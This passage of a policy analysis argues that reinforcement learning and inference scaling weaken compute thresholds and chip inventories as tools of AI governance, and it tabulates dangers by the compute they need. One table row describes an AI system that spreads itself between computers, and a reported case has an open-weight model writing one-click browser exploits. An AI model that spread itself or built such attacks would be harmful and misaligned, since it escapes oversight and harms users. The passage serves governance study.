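A small amount of this training can have a large effect. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was probably built from GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. On a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%, though part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer on each question. An experimental DeepSeek model improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

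Total training compute has become a worse guide to ability as a result. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the weaker model that OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates for other models show the same problem:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
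| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. The scores are too close to rank the last three models with any confidence, and the compute figures for two of them are little more than informed guesses. But those guesses would have to be wrong by a very large factor for ability to closely follow compute. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4, so some of the difference comes from ordinary progress in algorithms.

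It is unclear how much further reinforcement learning can go. Epoch AI found that the compute spent on it was growing tenfold every three to five months, which can't continue for long without using up the whole training budget. xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on it as on pre-training for Grok 4. Ord sees no large gain from this and thinks reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient use of compute at this scale. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument as a claim that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, but responds that the data behind this comparison are thin.

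Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task. This is inference, so the chips doing it can resemble chips that serve customers. The draft treaty has a separate limit for this kind of work, which would prohibit training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). The DeepSeek experiment would have exceeded that limit about sevenfold. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s would reach it in about six months.

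### Buying ability with inference

Anyone with a model's weights can also improve its answers after training by letting it reason for longer or try the same problem many times. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user put 10,000 times more compute into each answer. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not cover it. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times more compute on a question than the company's smallest reasoning model.

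As a fellow of the institute that wrote the draft treaty, Ruiloba Portilla tested this worry against published benchmark results. On one science test, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that larger models reached with 111,300, about 14 times as many. He estimates that cutting training compute tenfold usually requires about 25 times more inference. Both figures fall within an earlier published estimate of 10 to 100 times.

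If every tenfold cut in training compute took 25 times more inference, a thousandfold cut would take about 16,000 times more, close to Ord's figure. But in every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the gains from extra inference shrank as models used more tokens, and eventually stopped. Models with more training compute stayed ahead at every level of inference. He concludes that limits on training remain workable if those who set them allow for some extra ability from inference.

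His conclusion is more reassuring about services with many users than about someone who needs only a few answers. One H100 running a model of gpt-oss-120b's size could generate 1.6 million tokens in about three minutes, so such a user could keep running the model until extra tokens stopped improving the results. In most of the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla examined, newer models could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

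Ord also worries about developers who use inference to train the next model. The model works through problems slowly, a new model learns to give the same answers quickly, and the developer repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A neural network suggested moves, a search program ran the network thousands of times to find better ones, and the network then learned to choose those moves without the search. After 72 hours of training, the system won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

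By October 2025 no laboratory was known to have done the same with a language model, and Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence that anyone could be close. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, so the necessary answers are much cheaper to produce. If the method worked, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders noticing, since the EU's duties begin when the model goes on the market.

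### What this means for thresholds

Ord first published his analysis as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where he warned that inference could "derail" governance based on training compute. In the October 2025 version, he writes only that inference complicates such governance. He doesn't want regulators to abandon thresholds, because models trained with a lot of compute also gain from inference and will probably still be among the most capable.

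He suggests two fixes. A rule could cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models above perhaps 10^24 FLOP that developers have trained to reason at length, but it would lose the clear line that makes a threshold convenient. Alternatively, regulators could test what models can do when given a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for developers already requires them to take inference into account, and the Commission could use such tests when it adds models below its limit, but California's law would not allow this.

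In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim also argues that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. Inference does little to weaken a threshold used this way, since a regulator can add models that the threshold missed. It does more to weaken the draft treaty's ban, under which a run just below 10^24 FLOP is legal whatever the model can do afterwards.

### What still needs a large cluster

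Defenders of compute accounting have a good reply for large operations, which is that millions of AI agents working all day use a lot of compute, even though a single answer uses little. Sastry and colleagues note that governments could still identify who has the most capacity for inference. The next table applies the earlier assumptions to models that need more compute per copy, either because they are larger or because they reason for longer.

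| Compute per copy, relative to gpt-oss-120b | Copies on 16 H100s | H100s for a million copies | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3,100 | 5,100 | 6 megawatts |
| 10 times | 310 | 51,000 | 64 megawatts |
| 100 times | 31 | 510,000 | 640 megawatts |

In the bottom row, a million copies would take about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. No government could assemble that many chips without an accurate inventory showing it. Inference scaling strengthens this argument. If models have to compute 100 times longer to reach a new level of ability, the chips that trained a model can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord adds that theft then becomes less attractive to anyone who wants to use the model widely, because the thief still has to pay to run it. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments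 some time to study them.

The reply depends on an accurate inventory, which no one has. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is large enough to hide about 2.5 million copies in the bottom row. Inference is also easier to spread across sites than training, because the copies don't need to exchange data. Ord expects this to make data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls less effective. Inspectors looking for large buildings would miss a million agents spread over 500 small sites, although a register of chip owners might still reveal them.

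Efficiency gains also weaken the reply over time. If the number of chips needed for a given job fell tenfold a year, a deployment in the bottom row would move to the top row within two years. Kahn and Horowitz make the related point in AI Frontiers that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have far less reason to stockpile the chips a regime would count.

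### Dangers that need scale and dangers that do not

How much an inventory helps therefore depends on the danger.

| Danger | Computing needed | Use of a chip inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research that outpaces rivals | Many copies of the best models, and chips for their experiments | High, if the inventory is nearly complete |
| Replacing much of a workforce or running a large military operation | Many copies, day after day | High for now, falling as models become cheaper |
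| Propaganda tailored to each person | A small model and about a hundred chips | Low |
| A system that spreads itself between computers | One copy at first, then whatever it can take over | Low at first |
| Help with a chemical or biological weapon | One copy and a few long answers | None once the weights are available |
| Breaking into a particular program | One copy | None once the weights are available |

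In the third row's example, a model of gpt-oss-120b's size could write 1,000 tokens of propaganda a day for each of a country's 100 million people on only about 120 H100s, which would draw 150 kilowatts. An inventory accurate enough to rule that out would have to track nearly every chip.

For the last two rows, the number of copies hardly matters. Sastry and colleagues note that if a model designs a dangerous pathogen, a single user could share the design widely. Inference scaling makes this danger worse. Ord points out that someone who wants a few very good answers can use a lot of computing on each, so more models become good enough.

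The developers of the Firefox browser publish the repaired code for a security flaw before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the repair to work out the flaw. In a practical example published in October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six releases of the browser, it produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Sastry and colleagues used a price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. At that price, $1,000 buys 10^21 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about a month.

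Sastry and colleagues take the ease of copying models as a reason to regulate training, because inspectors can count the chips for a large run but cannot find every computer that later runs the model. On that view, a count is useful only before a dangerous model's weights leave the developer. After that, the defences lie outside any compute regime. Firefox's developers, for example, could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.
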